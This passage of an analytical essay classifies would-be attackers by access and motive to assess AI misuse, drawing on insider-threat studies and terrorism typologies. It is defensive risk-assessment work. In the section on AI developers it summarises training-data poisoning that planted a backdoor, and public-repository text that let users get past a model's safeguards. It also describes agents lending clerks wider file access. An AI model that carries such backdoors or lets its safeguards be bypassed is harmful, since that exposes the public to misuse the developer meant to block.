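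*Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and colleagues, 2009) describes a payroll manager who added her husband to the payroll every week, generated a paycheque for him and then removed him from the system. She took more than $300,000, and nobody noticed until about a year after she had left the company. Her job had already given her a login and knowledge of the payroll routine, whereas an outsider would have had to break into the network and work out how the payroll ran, or pay someone else to do it.

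A scale based on skill and money would rank her near the bottom, because she used her access in place of both. Firewalls and building locks mostly stop outsiders. Insiders are already past them and tend to know which rules nobody enforces.

### The CERT typology

Much of the evidence comes from CERT, a research division at Carnegie Mellon University that has studied insiders since 2001. Its collection grew from about 250 cases in 2009 to over 3,000 by the seventh edition of its insider-threat guide (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021). CERT sorts these cases mainly by what the insider did. The main types are sabotage of computer systems, theft of intellectual property, fraud, espionage and unintentional harm. The guide also lists workplace violence and misuse of authorised access.

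The 2009 edition has the most detailed comparison of the first three types. Cappelli and colleagues analysed 190 US cases, and the sabotage, theft and fraud among them took place between 1996 and 2007. They used CERT's older names for two types: "theft for business advantage" for theft of intellectual property, and "theft or modification for financial gain" for fraud.

| | Sabotage | Theft of intellectual property | Fraud |
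|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 80 | 24 | 77 |
| Position | Technical, mostly with administrator or other privileged access when hired | Scientists, programmers and engineers (71%); sales staff (29%) | Low-level and non-technical, e.g. data entry |
| Still employed at the time | Mostly not | 75% | All but five |
| Timing | Outside working hours, usually after a dismissal, dispute or other setback | Almost 70% within three weeks of resigning | Working hours; about a third lasted more than a year |
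| Access | 30% used their own login | 88% had authorised access | 85% used their own login |
| Reason | Usually revenge; over half seemed disgruntled | A new job or a competing business | Money |
| Recruited by outsiders | None | Under 25% | Half of those who stole information; under a third of those who altered it |

Few of these attacks were technically demanding. Only 16% of the frauds and 35% of the sabotage cases involved sophisticated techniques, such as a logic bomb (hidden code that does its damage later). None of the 24 people who stole intellectual property needed administrator privileges, although many companies fear that administrators will steal information.

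Most saboteurs no longer had authorised access when they attacked. They used a colleague's password, a shared account the company had forgotten to close, or a secret account they had set up before leaving. A taxonomy that counts only current employees as insiders would therefore exclude most of these attackers.

The fraud cases also show that outsiders can acquire access. In a recurring pattern, an outsider found a badly paid clerk who could see customers' records, bought copies and used them for identity theft. Such an outsider has access for as long as the clerk cooperates.

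Cappelli and colleagues left out espionage involving classified information, so there are no matching figures for spies. CERT does collect such cases. Its *Insider Threat Database Structure* describes the collection at a later stage, when it held more than 700 cases of sabotage, fraud, theft and espionage in which a US court had found the insider guilty.

The CERT National Insider Threat Center's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Sixth Edition* (2018) counts more than 150 cases of unintentional harm in four classes: accidental disclosure, falling for phishing or similar tricks, lost paper records and lost devices. The insiders in these cases had no grievance and are not attackers in the sense used here, but they matter because an attacker can exploit them, as a phisher does.

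### Where researchers agree

*Insight into Insiders and IT* (Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues, 2018) reviews more than 200 works on insiders and quotes eleven definitions of "insider". Eight mention access. The other three refer to knowledge of confidential data, to privileges, and to the power to break a security rule, which are close to the same idea.

The taxonomies in the survey agree less. Many separate deliberate from accidental harm, and Homoliak and colleagues use this distinction to organise their review. Several also sort insiders by motive, role or knowledge of the system. One scheme sorts insiders into three levels by how they came to attack: self-motivated insiders decide alone, recruited insiders agree to help a third party, and planted insiders take the job in order to attack.

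Researchers also disagree about who counts as an insider. Some include "masqueraders", who use a stolen login, even if they have never worked for the organisation. Others count them as outsiders until they know enough to pass for the real user. Cleaners are also hard to classify, because they may have no computer account but can read papers on a desk or attach a device that records keystrokes.

Bishop and colleagues, whom Homoliak and colleagues cite, avoid the argument over who counts as an insider by treating it as a matter of degree. They define a person as an insider only in relation to particular data or a particular resource. A cleaner, for example, is an insider to the office but an outsider to the payroll database. This definition suits AI misuse best, because a person may have access to a dangerous laboratory but not to a powerful model, or the other way round.

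### The critical path

CERT's types describe what insiders did and the jobs they held. Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, a 2015 article in the CIA's journal, try to explain how an employee becomes an attacker. Their account has four elements, which tend to accumulate in this order:

1. Personal predispositions, such as a psychiatric disorder that affects judgement, a history of breaking rules, or contacts with an adversary.
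2. Stressors, which may be personal, professional or financial.
3. Concerning behaviour that colleagues or managers could notice.
4. A problematic response by the organisation, such as ignoring the behaviour or dismissing the person abruptly.

They apply it to Aaron Alexis, who attacked the Washington Navy Yard in September 2013. He had a long history of psychological problems and arrests, and he was short of money. He told police that people were following him and sending vibrations into his body. Police records documented the danger, but neither his employer nor the organisation responsible for security clearances had looked at them.

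The figures in the article come from several earlier studies. Of 24 convicted US spies, 20 had difficulties with alcohol. In another study, 78% of insiders had had at least one bad experience at work before they contacted a foreign government, and 92% before they handed over secrets. In a study of attacks on computer systems, 80% of the offenders had already come to their organisation's attention for behaviour such as lateness, arguments or security violations.

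Later work also emphasises people and organisations. Shaw's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* adds "crime scripts" to the elements of the path. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* attributes most failures to prevent or detect insider incidents to human behaviour, such as colleagues' delays in reporting what they had seen, rather than to weak technology.

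The critical path largely leaves out what the insider can access. The framework in *Understanding Insider Threat* (Nurse and colleagues, 2014) includes it, linking a catalyst, such as a dismissal, to the person's characteristics, the steps of the attack, and the organisation's assets and weaknesses. An assessor using it would record the technician's quarrel with a manager and desire for revenge, as well as the pumps and the passwords that give access to them.

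Shaw and Sellers overstate their case when they write that "Normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". Nearly 80% of the intellectual property thieves in CERT's cases had already accepted another job or started a competing company. Some were surprised to learn that taking their own work with them was a crime. An ordinary career move seems to explain many of these thefts at least as well as a troubled personality.

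### Warning signs and false alarms

Shaw and Sellers concede that the ability to predict who will attack is "not well established". These studies mostly cover insiders who were caught, so those who gave no warning are probably under-represented. The figures also lack a comparison group. 92% of the insiders had a bad experience at work before handing over secrets, but most honest employees probably have one at some point too.

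How informative a warning sign is depends on how much more common it is among attackers than among everyone else:

odds of attack given the sign = odds before × P(sign | attacker) / P(sign | non-attacker)

Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, two of whom will attack. Suppose 80% of attackers show some concerning behaviour, as in the study of computer attacks, and 10% of other employees do too. This behaviour is then eight times as common among attackers, which would be impressive for a psychological measure. But if the company flagged everyone who showed it, it would still flag about 500 innocent employees along with one or two attackers.

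These false alarms could also cause attacks. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost his job for spying on executives' communications and hacked the company several years later. He said he did it because security staff had treated him rudely and humiliated him. A company that interrogated all 500 of its flagged employees might give some of them a similar grievance.

Signs of actual planning are probably far more specific to attackers, but insiders do not always show them. In a study of attacks on financial firms, the planning was noticeable in 37% of cases, and in 31% someone else had detailed information about the insider's plans or activities. The critical path is therefore most useful for its main purpose, deciding where to look more closely once an employee has come to attention. An AI developer cannot use it to estimate how many of its staff or users will become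 attackers.

An assessor can do more with an attacker's position than with motive, because a tester can easily give participants an employee's login but not a grievance that has built up over years.

### A model in the hands of someone already inside

Suppose an attack on the water company's pumps requires both access to the controls and the skill to misuse them, and that the two are independent:

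P(success) = P(access) × P(skill)

An outsider has a 2% chance of getting access, and the technician already has it. Both have a 30% chance of completing the technical part alone and a 90% chance with a model's help. The outsider's overall chance therefore rises from 0.6% to 1.8%, and the technician's rises from 30% to 90%. The model triples both chances of success, but it adds 1.2 percentage points for the outsider and 60 for the technician.

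An uplift trial that reports only the ratio would not show this difference, and a trial in which every participant starts outside the network would measure only the smaller increase. Cyber testers can measure both increases by running the same test twice, once with no access and once with an ordinary employee's login.

The calculation assumes that the model does not help anyone gain access. AI agents that find exposed passwords, like those the NCSC observed, reduce an insider's advantage, but much less so when the attacker has to be physically next to the equipment.

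Models could also weaken the link between an insider's position and the type of attack they carry out. In CERT's cases, technical staff committed sabotage and clerks committed fraud, presumably in part because few clerks could write a logic bomb. A clerk with a capable model may be able to write one. The cases in the 2009 comparison are too old to show whether this is happening, so an assessor should not assume that a non-technical insider will commit only fraud.

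Companies can unintentionally expand an employee's access when they deploy AI agents. If an agent can read every department's files and takes instructions from anyone on the staff, a clerk may be able to use it to get documents that the clerk's own account can't open. An assessor should then record the agent's permissions separately from the clerk's.

### Insiders at AI developers

The most obvious asset inside an AI company is the model weights. RAND places insiders at OC3, which indicates roughly how much security is needed to stop them from stealing the weights, but not which insiders have access to which assets.

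Employees may be able to misuse a model without stealing anything. Developers work with models before release, and they use versions with fewer refusals to test for dangerous abilities. An employee who can query such a version gets help that an outside user would need a jailbreak to obtain. Safeguards that begin only at release do not cover this employee, which is one reason to require some safeguards during development, as OpenAI does for models at its Critical threshold.

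A third kind of access is the ability to change a model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) lists insiders among the attackers who might sabotage a model or train it to serve the attacker's interests. It cites Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Someone who can add documents to the training data may therefore be able to do serious damage without access to the weights.

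That person does not have to work for the developer. Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text later let users get past the model's safeguards. This outsider had a small part of an insider's access to the training data.

Access to knowledge is harder to restrict than access to files. For algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend increasingly strict compartmentalisation, so that fewer people know the whole of a valuable technique. This limits what any one insider can reveal, but at the highest levels it would also restrict how researchers travel and talk to each other.

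On 9 October 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, TechSpot reported that month in *OpenAI employee arrested...*. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by Ifeng, so the case is not evidence that an insider attack took place. But a company that looked only at who could download the weights would overlook insiders who could enter a room and record executives' conversations.

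### Laboratories and the anthrax letters

For biological and chemical weapons, the relevant access may be to materials, equipment and years of practice. In the best-known case, someone posted letters containing anthrax bacteria to US news organisations and two senators in autumn 2001, killing five people and making 17 others ill.

The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters were sent by one person acting alone, Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence. The Department of Justice closed the case in 2010.

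Part of the evidence was genetic and linked the letters to a flask that Ivins was responsible for. In 2011, a US National Academies committee that reviewed the science found the genetic results consistent with that link, but concluded that the science alone could not establish where the bacteria came from. The committee did not judge the rest of the FBI's case or say whether Ivins was guilty.

Investigators could use access to narrow the suspects to people who could have obtained the material, but not to identify the sender. By the FBI's count, more than a hundred people had access to the flask's contents. Investigators had earlier spent years investigating another scientist who had once worked at the same laboratory. The government later cleared him and paid a settlement worth about $5.8 million.

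If the FBI was right about Ivins, a language model would have given him very little. He already had the material, a suitable laboratory and long experience working with it. A model might matter more to a colleague with the same access but less experience, such as a technician from another field or a new employee. It could explain what they did not know, and their job would give them the material and laboratory, which a model cannot supply.

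Assessors should distinguish between expert and inexperienced laboratory insiders. An expert is dangerous with or without a model, so the risk is high but the uplift from the model is low, while an inexperienced insider may be less dangerous at first but gain more from the model. AI developers' policies rarely make this distinction because they almost never mention what an attacker can obtain.

Access to materials is also harder to build into a trial than a login is. Researchers can let participants practise with harmless substitutes in a real laboratory and compare them with people who have only written instructions. They cannot hand out the dangerous material, so they have to account for its effect in the risk estimate.

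### Vetted users

A developer may decide that a model is too dangerous to release to everyone but too useful to withhold entirely. Anthropic, for example, limited public access to Claude Mythos Preview. A developer can offer such a model to vetted users, such as security companies that want to find flaws before attackers do. These users may get a more capable model than the public has, or one that refuses less.

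Vetted users become insiders with respect to the model, even though they work for someone else. Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) likewise counts trusted business partners as insiders, along with employees and contractors. In 2009, Cappelli and colleagues had already noted a rise in crimes by partners' staff.

Vetting should work best against planted insiders, who seek access to misuse it and may have a false identity or a suspicious history. It is weaker against people who pass honestly and change later, after a dismissal or an approach from a criminal. It does not stop a masquerader who steals an approved user's login.

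The developer also depends on its customers to report who has left. Most of the saboteurs CERT studied were former employees, and many used accounts that should have been disabled. If a security company dismisses an analyst on Friday and tells the developer on Monday, the analyst may still be able to use the model over the weekend. Shared team accounts are worse, because the developer may be unable to tell who is using them.

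Numbers matter here too. Suppose a developer approves 50 organisations, each of which gives the model to 200 people, and that each person has an independent one in 10,000 chance of misusing it. The chance of at least one misuse is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

A developer that thought of its programme as 50 trusted customers would probably expect a much lower figure. But releasing the model to a million people with the same tendency to misuse it would mean about 100 misusers instead of one. Vetted users are also easier to trace, and in most of CERT's cases the insider was identified from system logs. The programme therefore probably reduces risk a great deal if the model would otherwise have been public, but it adds risk if the developer would otherwise have kept the model inside the company.

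### Access to what?

Classifying attackers by access also works for AI misuse, but the categories "internal" and "external" are too coarse. An assessor has to specify what the attacker can reach: a model's weights, a less restricted version of the model, its training data, a laboratory's materials or the target's controls. Gardner and colleagues similarly advise companies to ask, for each critical asset, who has authorised access, what kind it is, how often anyone audits it and how the company revokes it.

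The kind of access is as important as the asset. Permission to query a model does not necessarily include permission to copy it, or permission to copy it the ability to alter it. The entry should also include how long the access lasts and who monitors it. The water company technician's entry for model weights would be "none", while the entry for the pumps might be "can change pump settings, remotely, without a second person's approval; passwords still valid a month after dismissal".

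Described this way, an attacker's access is usually the same with and without AI, because a model does not grant access. The exceptions, which an assessor can list separately, are stolen passwords that a model helps to find and permissions that an attacker borrows from an AI agent. Tests can hold access constant, most easily for cyberattacks.

CERT's cases are good evidence that access affects harm, because they show people with modest skills causing losses that would have taken an outsider much more effort. The evidence on how often this happens is weaker. In a 2017 survey that Gardner and colleagues quote, organisations attributed 20% of electronic crimes to known or suspected insiders, and 30% of respondents thought insiders did more damage than outsiders. These figures reflect opinions and suspicions, and nobody knows how many people had the same access and never misused it.

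## Motive: how terrorism studies classify groups and individuals

Most people with access to something dangerous have no wish to misuse it. Intel's ten motives describe why some people do, but only in general terms. "Ideology", for example, covers both a separatist who phones in a warning before a bombing and a cult leader who hopes to start the final war. Terrorism researchers have tried to tell such attackers apart with typologies that sort groups and individuals by their ideology, the audience whose support they need, the scope of their aims and their attitude to mass killing.

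An attacker's ideology, the scope of their aims, their attitude to mass killing and their audience often go together, so many typologies use ideology as a stand-in for the other three. Only ideology is strictly a motive. The scope of aims and the attitude to mass killing are matters of intent, and an audience is something the attacker might lose.

### Ideology

*The Radical Group in Context*, a pair of articles by Post, Ruby and Shaw (2002), sorts radical groups into five types, most of them taken from an older handbook on terrorism.

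| Type | What such groups want | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalist-separatist | A separate state for their ethnic group | Provisional IRA, ETA in Spain, Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka |
| Social revolutionary (left-wing) | The overthrow of capitalism | Red Army Faction, Red Brigades, Shining Path in Peru |
| Right-wing | To keep or restore the dominance of a majority | Ku Klux Klan, neo-Nazi groups |
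| Religious fundamentalist | To defend their faith, as a radical cleric interprets it | Hamas, Hizballah |
| New religion | To survive a struggle with an enemy that a closed cult has demonised | Aum Shinrikyo |

Other schemes add a type for single-issue groups, such as violent opponents of abortion or animal experiments, which fit none of these five well.

A group's ideology is a rough guide to whom it will attack but a poor guide to how many people it is willing to kill. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh deliberately made 751 people in Oregon ill, apparently to keep voters at home during a county election, but nobody died. In March 1995, Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult led by Shoko Asahara, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least twelve people and injuring more than a thousand. Both groups were new religions with revered leaders, but Rajneesh's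 followers wanted control of a county, while Aum Shinrikyo wanted to bring on the apocalypse.

### Groups that need supporters

Many researchers believe that a group's need for support limits its violence. Tucker's *Toxic Terror* (2000), a book of case studies on chemical and biological terrorism, sets out the argument. Groups with concrete political aims want a concession from a government or sympathy for their cause, so they have to judge how much violence their audience will accept. An indiscriminate attack could kill their own supporters, put off future ones and provoke a crackdown that destroys the group. Planning one could also divide its members, and anyone who left over it might become an informant. Tucker reports that nationalist and social-revolutionary groups have not historically sought chemical or biological weapons.

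In the 1990s, several analysts replied that a "new breed" of terrorists had no such audience to lose. They pointed to the bombings of the World Trade Center in 1993 and a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, both meant to kill civilians indiscriminately. The historian Walter Laqueur thought the danger was especially great because fanatics were becoming more ruthless just as weapons of mass killing were becoming easier to obtain. Tucker doubts that the breed was new. Neo-Nazi cells and violent cults had existed for decades, but scholars had largely ignored them and concentrated on conventional political groups.

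Supporters sometimes favor violence over restraint. *The Radical Milieu* (Malthaner and Waldmann, 2014) describes a terrorist group's immediate social environment, which shares the group's objectives and approves of certain forms of violence. A group that depends on this milieu can ignore the wider population it claims to represent. For four of the five types, the experts whom Post and colleagues consulted considered pressure from supporters an important sign that a group might turn to terrorism. Competition for recruits can also push a group toward violence if a rival gains prestige from its attacks.

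Supporters may also care little about the deaths of distant enemies. According to an old rule of thumb, terrorists want a lot of people watching but not a lot dead. Cragin and Daly (2004), in *The Dynamic Terrorist Threat*, thought this had changed, because al Qaeda had made killing as many Americans as possible one of its main objectives. Al Qaeda needed to keep its sympathisers, but few of them were likely to be among the victims. The argument about restraint is therefore strongest when supporters and victims live side by side, or when the weapon is a contagious disease that could spread to supporters wherever they live.

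Restraint is also not the only explanation for the historical pattern. Tucker mentions that political groups may have avoided chemical and biological weapons because the technology was unfamiliar and dangerous to handle, or because they had moral objections. The difference matters for AI misuse because a model could explain an unfamiliar technology but would not make a group's supporters more forgiving. All of these explanations predict that the groups would not seek such weapons, so the fact that they didn't cannot show which explanation is right.

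### Hostility and capability on separate scales

Cragin and Daly of RAND wrote for the US Air Force after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They scored 22 groups separately for intentions and capabilities to find out which most threatened the United States.

| Score | Intentions | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anti-American rhetoric, or a goal of destabilising an important US partner | Can kill or injure at least 50 people in one attack |
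| 2 | Association with a group that seeks to attack Americans | Can deliberately target unguarded foreigners |
| 3 | Anti-Western ideology, or significant attacks on an important US partner | Can kill or injure at least 150 people in one attack |
| 4 | Attacks on Americans for the sake of a local cause | Can strike guarded targets |
| 5 | Attacks that focus on US targets | Can coordinate several attacks |

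The capability scale deliberately starts high, and a group that does not reach the first step scores 0. RAND's database contained 1,028 international terrorist attacks from 1998 to 2002, which on average killed about one person and injured three. Only 60 of the attacks reached any of the five steps.

In a matrix of the two scores, Al Qaeda (5 for intentions, 5 for capabilities), the Colombian group FARC (4 and 3) and Hizballah (3 and 4) are in the corner where both are high, and Cragin and Daly recommend giving them priority. The Tamil Tigers score 0 and 5 because they were very capable but had shown no hostility to the United States. Palestinian Islamic Jihad scores 4 and 1. A single threat ranking might have put these two groups side by side, although the Tigers would become dangerous to Americans if their intentions changed and Islamic Jihad if it became more skilled. A capable AI model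 could more easily supply skill than change a group's intentions.

The "intentions" score measures hostility to the United States, not how many people a group wants to kill, and Cragin and Daly chose not to study motives more fully. The steps on the scale also mix different criteria. Egyptian Islamic Jihad gets a 3 for intentions in 1982 because it had assassinated Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, the year before, although its rhetoric was not really anti-American until it joined forces with al Qaeda. The same assassination earns only a 2 for capabilities, even though a president is a guarded target, which the scale rates a 4.

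Cragin and Daly plotted four groups' positions in the matrix for 1982, 1992 and 2002 to see how they changed. Shining Path began with a score of 1 on both scales, became more capable with money from the drug trade, then collapsed after losing its leaders and its local support. Hizballah remained highly capable, but its intentions score fell from 4 to 3 after Israel withdrew from Lebanon. Egyptian Islamic Jihad lost much of its capability in a government crackdown and eventually merged with al Qaeda. Abu Sayyaf, in the Philippines, appeared in the early 1990s with low scores and became more hostile to the United States after al Qaeda began to help it.

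Outside help let some groups skip steps. With training from Iran's Revolutionary Guards, Hizballah developed from a collection of disorganised militias into a serious threat within two or three years. Help could also change whom a group attacked. Abu Sayyaf had mostly attacked local Christians but turned to American and other Western targets after Osama bin Laden's network trained and funded it. Egyptian Islamic Jihad made a similar change against the wishes of many of its members.

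Capability and intentions changed together in these cases because the helper had aims of its own. A group could get some of the same technical training from an AI model without taking on a sponsor's aims. Its capability would then rise while its intentions stayed the same, and analysts who watch for contact with foreign sponsors would see nothing unusual.

### Signs that a group is turning to terrorism

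Post and colleagues ask an earlier question: how likely is a radical group to take up terrorism at all? One of them, Eric Shaw, later co-wrote the critical-path account of how employees become attackers, and the two frameworks have a similar shape. The risk to assess comes from four overlapping fields:

1. The historical and cultural background, such as past communal violence.
2. Other actors, including the government, supporters and rival groups.
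3. The group itself, including its ideology, its leader and how it recruits.
4. The immediate situation, especially events that could trigger violence, such as the killing of a leader.

The fields contain 32 variables, each with signs that an analyst could observe. Six terrorism scholars helped choose the variables over several rounds. Each scholar submitted a list separately, the researchers combined the lists, and the scholars then evaluated the result. One of the six, Ehud Sprinzak, had earlier proposed a scheme with eleven weighted signs that added up to a "Terrorism Potential Index". Post and colleagues used no weights because they thought there was too little data to justify them.

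The scholars then rated how relevant each sign was for each type of group. The table gives a few of the ratings.

| Sign | Nationalist | Religious fundamentalist | New religion | Social revolutionary | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The region has a history of communal conflict | high | high | medium | high | high |
| Supporters press the group to use violence | high | high | none | high | high |
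| The leader is surrounded by sycophants | medium | medium | high | medium | medium |
| Members follow the leader uncritically | medium | medium | high | medium | low |
| The group recruits people with special education, e.g. in microbiology | high | high | high | high | high |

The scholars thought that supporters were irrelevant to new religions and that the leader's hold over members was unusually important. They were least confident about these ratings because few such groups had turned to terrorism, and those only recently.

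Post and colleagues suggest a two-stage assessment. Analysts would first use public information about the background to pick out groups of concern, and then look closely at what happens inside them. By the researchers' own ratings, the background matters least for cults, so the first stage would work badly for them. Analysts might therefore never reach the second stage for a group like Aum, even though the first article opens with the authorities' failure to notice Aum.

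Post and colleagues had also not tested the framework on specific cases, and several of the highest-rated signs, such as acquiring weapons and rehearsing attacks, appear only when an attack is already in preparation. Recruiting specialists is a more useful sign because it can come years earlier. Aum, for example, recruited microbiologists and chemists with PhDs. But a group that can get expert advice from an AI model might need fewer such recruits, and investigators could then miss this early warning.

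### Groups that sought chemical or biological weapons

Tucker's contributors studied a narrower set of attackers, twelve groups and individuals who had reportedly sought or used chemical or biological weapons between 1945 and 1998. They worked from court documents, declassified files and interviews, including some with former terrorists, because many academic accounts of these incidents were wrong.

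Tucker compares the cases to find characteristic motives and patterns of behaviour. Recurring traits include a charismatic leader, an apocalyptic ideology and no outside constituency. The attackers also tended to be loners or splinter groups, to combine paranoia with grandiosity, and to see their aggression as self-defence. Most of these traits describe how a group is organised and how it sees its enemies, so they can apply to a left-wing cell as well as to a cult.

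The twelve cases were the ones the literature cited most often, and Tucker concedes that they are not a representative sample. More importantly, all twelve had at least a reported interest in these weapons. Comparing them can show that such attackers often had a charismatic leader, but not how many groups with charismatic leaders never wanted such weapons. Finding that out requires a comparison with other groups, which later statistical studies tried to make.

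Tucker cites a 1994 survey that counted more than 244 incidents of chemical and biological terrorism since the First World War, including threats. Only a quarter were linked to political motives. The rest involved criminals, disgruntled employees and people with severe mental illness, among others. A typology based on ideology would therefore leave out most of these attackers. However, the survey defined terrorism very broadly, to include deliberate contamination of food and drugs, and none of the incidents Tucker reviews caused mass casualties. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) confirms that attacks of this kind are still rare, so any typology of the attackers rests on few cases.

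### People who might want to end humanity

An attacker who wants to kill thousands of people may still want most of humanity to survive. The philosopher Émile Torres looks for those who do not. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, describes several classes:

- Apocalyptic terrorists believe that the world must be destroyed to be saved.
- Some future ecoterrorists might see human extinction as necessary to save the biosphere.
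- Idiosyncratic attackers, such as some school shooters, want to kill as many people as possible before they die.
- Negative utilitarians hold that morality is about reducing suffering, and a few might conclude that it would be best if nobody were left to suffer.

Torres's list also includes rogue states and superintelligent machines, though the machines are not attackers in the sense used here. *The map of agents which may create x-risks*, a response to Torres, proposes adding superpowers.

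*Who shapes global risk*, a summary of Torres's later papers, describes a thought experiment for deciding who belongs on the list: in effect, would the person press a button that ended the world? Most conventional terrorists would not. Rebels who want to free their country, for example, have no reason to kill everyone in it. James Ellison, who led an American far-right militia called The Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord, might have. He believed that Christ would return only after an apocalyptic race war, so starting one would bring the Second Coming closer.

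Asking who would press the button leaves capability aside. This suits an assessment of AI misuse, because it identifies people who would become dangerous if a model gave them skills they lack. But nobody can observe who would press it. Some people who say they would are surely exaggerating, and others would keep quiet. There also seems to be no estimate of how many people would press it.

Ellison is hard to classify because he wanted a war, not human extinction. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (2023), Torres handles this problem by classifying aims separately from motives, which is the same as distinguishing intent from motive. The four aims are to kill a large part of humanity, to destroy civilisation, to trigger global violence or an apocalyptic war, and to cause human extinction. One ecoterrorist might want to destroy civilisation but leave some people alive, while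 another with the same beliefs might want extinction.

These classes cover only a small share of the attackers who could do enormous harm. *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology* points out that far more people and states might start a global catastrophe than would want to exterminate humanity. A developer that considered only those who want to exterminate humanity would overlook a government that uses a biological weapon in a war and loses control of it.

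### Attackers who act alone

Most of the signs that Post and colleagues list cannot apply to a lone attacker, who has no recruitment policy or factions. Cragin and Daly exclude lone attackers.

In 1998 Robert Blitzer, a former FBI counterterrorism chief whom Tucker cites, divided the people behind chemical and biological incidents in the United States into two categories. The first covered "lone offenders" who were mentally unstable, wanted revenge for personal grievances or were pursuing vendettas. The second covered extreme elements of right-wing groups. This classification combines motive with the number of attackers, so it is unclear where someone with right-wing beliefs who acts alone belongs.

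Raffaello Pantucci's *A Typology of Lone Wolves* (2011) sorts Islamist attackers by their contact with other extremists. A "loner" has only read or watched extremist material. A "lone wolf" has had some contact with extremists but acts without instructions, while a "lone attacker" attacks alone under an organisation's direction. A fourth category covers small groups with no formal link to a larger one. Because all of these people claim the same ideology, the types are more useful for identifying who might have helped or noticed them than for explaining why they attack.

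Post and colleagues place individuals in "communities of belief", whose members share an ideology but have no common leader or chain of command. Timothy McVeigh, who bombed the federal building in Oklahoma City, belonged to no militia but acted on the ideas of the American far right. The framework includes only one warning sign for such communities, a shift in their literature towards advocating violence against specific targets. Police could use this sign to recognise that a community is becoming more dangerous, but not to identify which of thousands of readers will act.

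Some lone attackers may have no ideology. The US Department of Justice suggested that Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters of 2001, wanted to revive support for his struggling vaccine work. If so, he would fit none of the five types of radical group, and his job at the laboratory would be a better indicator of the danger he posed than his beliefs were.

Lone attackers also avoid some of the restraints on groups. They have no organisation for a government to destroy and no colleagues who might object to mass killing and go to the police. The disadvantage in the past was that they had to do everything themselves. An AI model can take over some of the work without the risk that a colleague will inform on them, although the developer of a hosted model might notice and report what they are doing.

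### Aum Shinrikyo under three schemes

Much of this literature discusses Aum, and the schemes classify it differently. Cragin and Daly did not score Aum, but their criteria can be applied to its actions.

| Scheme | Classification of Aum | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cragin and Daly | Intentions 3, capabilities at least 3 | It attacked the capital of an important US partner and injured more than 150 people |
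| Post and colleagues | New religion, with strong signs of risk inside the group | Asahara had total control of a closed organisation that recruited scientists |
| Torres | Apocalyptic terrorist, with the aim of triggering an apocalyptic war | It wanted to bring about the final struggle |

Aum might get a 5 for capabilities because its members released the sarin on several trains at about the same time. But Cragin and Daly reserve that score for sophisticated operations, and the attack was crude in other ways.

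Aum looks dangerous under all three schemes after the subway attack, but the schemes differ more in what they would have shown an analyst beforehand. An analyst who did not know that Aum had already used chemical weapons would have had few attacks to score and might have given it low marks on both of Cragin and Daly's scales. Post and colleagues' scheme would have drawn attention to the recruits, and both their scheme and Torres's would have drawn attention to Asahara's published prophecies.

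The classifications also differ on which groups resemble Aum. Aum scores 3 for intentions, the same as Hizballah and Hamas, which have large constituencies and local aims. Post and colleagues separate it from both. Torres would put it with Ellison's militia, which many analysts would call right-wing. It is less clear that Asahara would have pressed a button that killed everyone, since leaders who expect an apocalypse usually expect the righteous to survive it. Torres's later list of aims fits him better than the original test.

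None of the three schemes records how close a group came to succeeding with a particular weapon, which matters most for estimating uplift. Aum had assets of more than $1 billion and trained scientists, yet Tucker reports that all ten of its attempted biological attacks between 1990 and 1995 failed. A group with Aum's aims and money that lacked only some knowledge could gain a great deal from a capable model. Cragin and Daly's scale measures casualties regardless of the weapon, so Aum's success with sarin would hide its failures with biological weapons. The other two schemes identify Aum's motive but do not measure its progress toward a biological attack.

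### Mixed motives, hindsight and change

Many groups fit more than one ideology. *Millenarian aspects of white supremacist movements* (Barkun, 1989) found that many white supremacist organisations that observers call political pursue their political aims to fulfil religious beliefs about the end of the world. Post and colleagues acknowledge that Hamas and other radical Islamist groups share nationalist aims with secular ones.

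The choice of label can change the assessment. Suppose a small white supremacist sect expects the apocalypse, and some of its supporters demand an attack. An analyst who classifies the sect as right-wing would treat the demand as an important sign, but one who classifies it as a new religion would ignore it. Recording several motives for each group, as the STIX format for cyberattacks allows, would remove the need to pick one label, but the analyst would still have to decide which label's ratings to use.

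Hindsight makes the types look more reliable than they are. Post and colleagues added new religions to the older typology with Aum as their example, so Aum was bound to fit. They also describe Asahara's 1992 book, in which he declared himself the Christ, as an alarming turn, but admit that they do so "with the wisdom of hindsight". Most apocalyptic cults withdraw from society and wait for the end, so an analyst in 1992 would have had to explain why Aum was different.

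Groups also change, so a classification may be accurate only for a particular period. Ellison's militia began as an ordinary Christian fundamentalist community. The Weather Underground split from a student movement because its members thought peaceful protest was achieving too little. Egyptian Islamic Jihad spent years fighting its own government before it joined a global war against the United States. In 1999 its members voted out the leader who had made that change, but they asked him back a year later.

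This is especially hard for a developer that releases a model's weights. It can study the groups that exist at release, but it cannot recall the model if a peaceful group turns violent five years later.

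## Whether motive and organisation predict the pursuit of mass-casualty weapons

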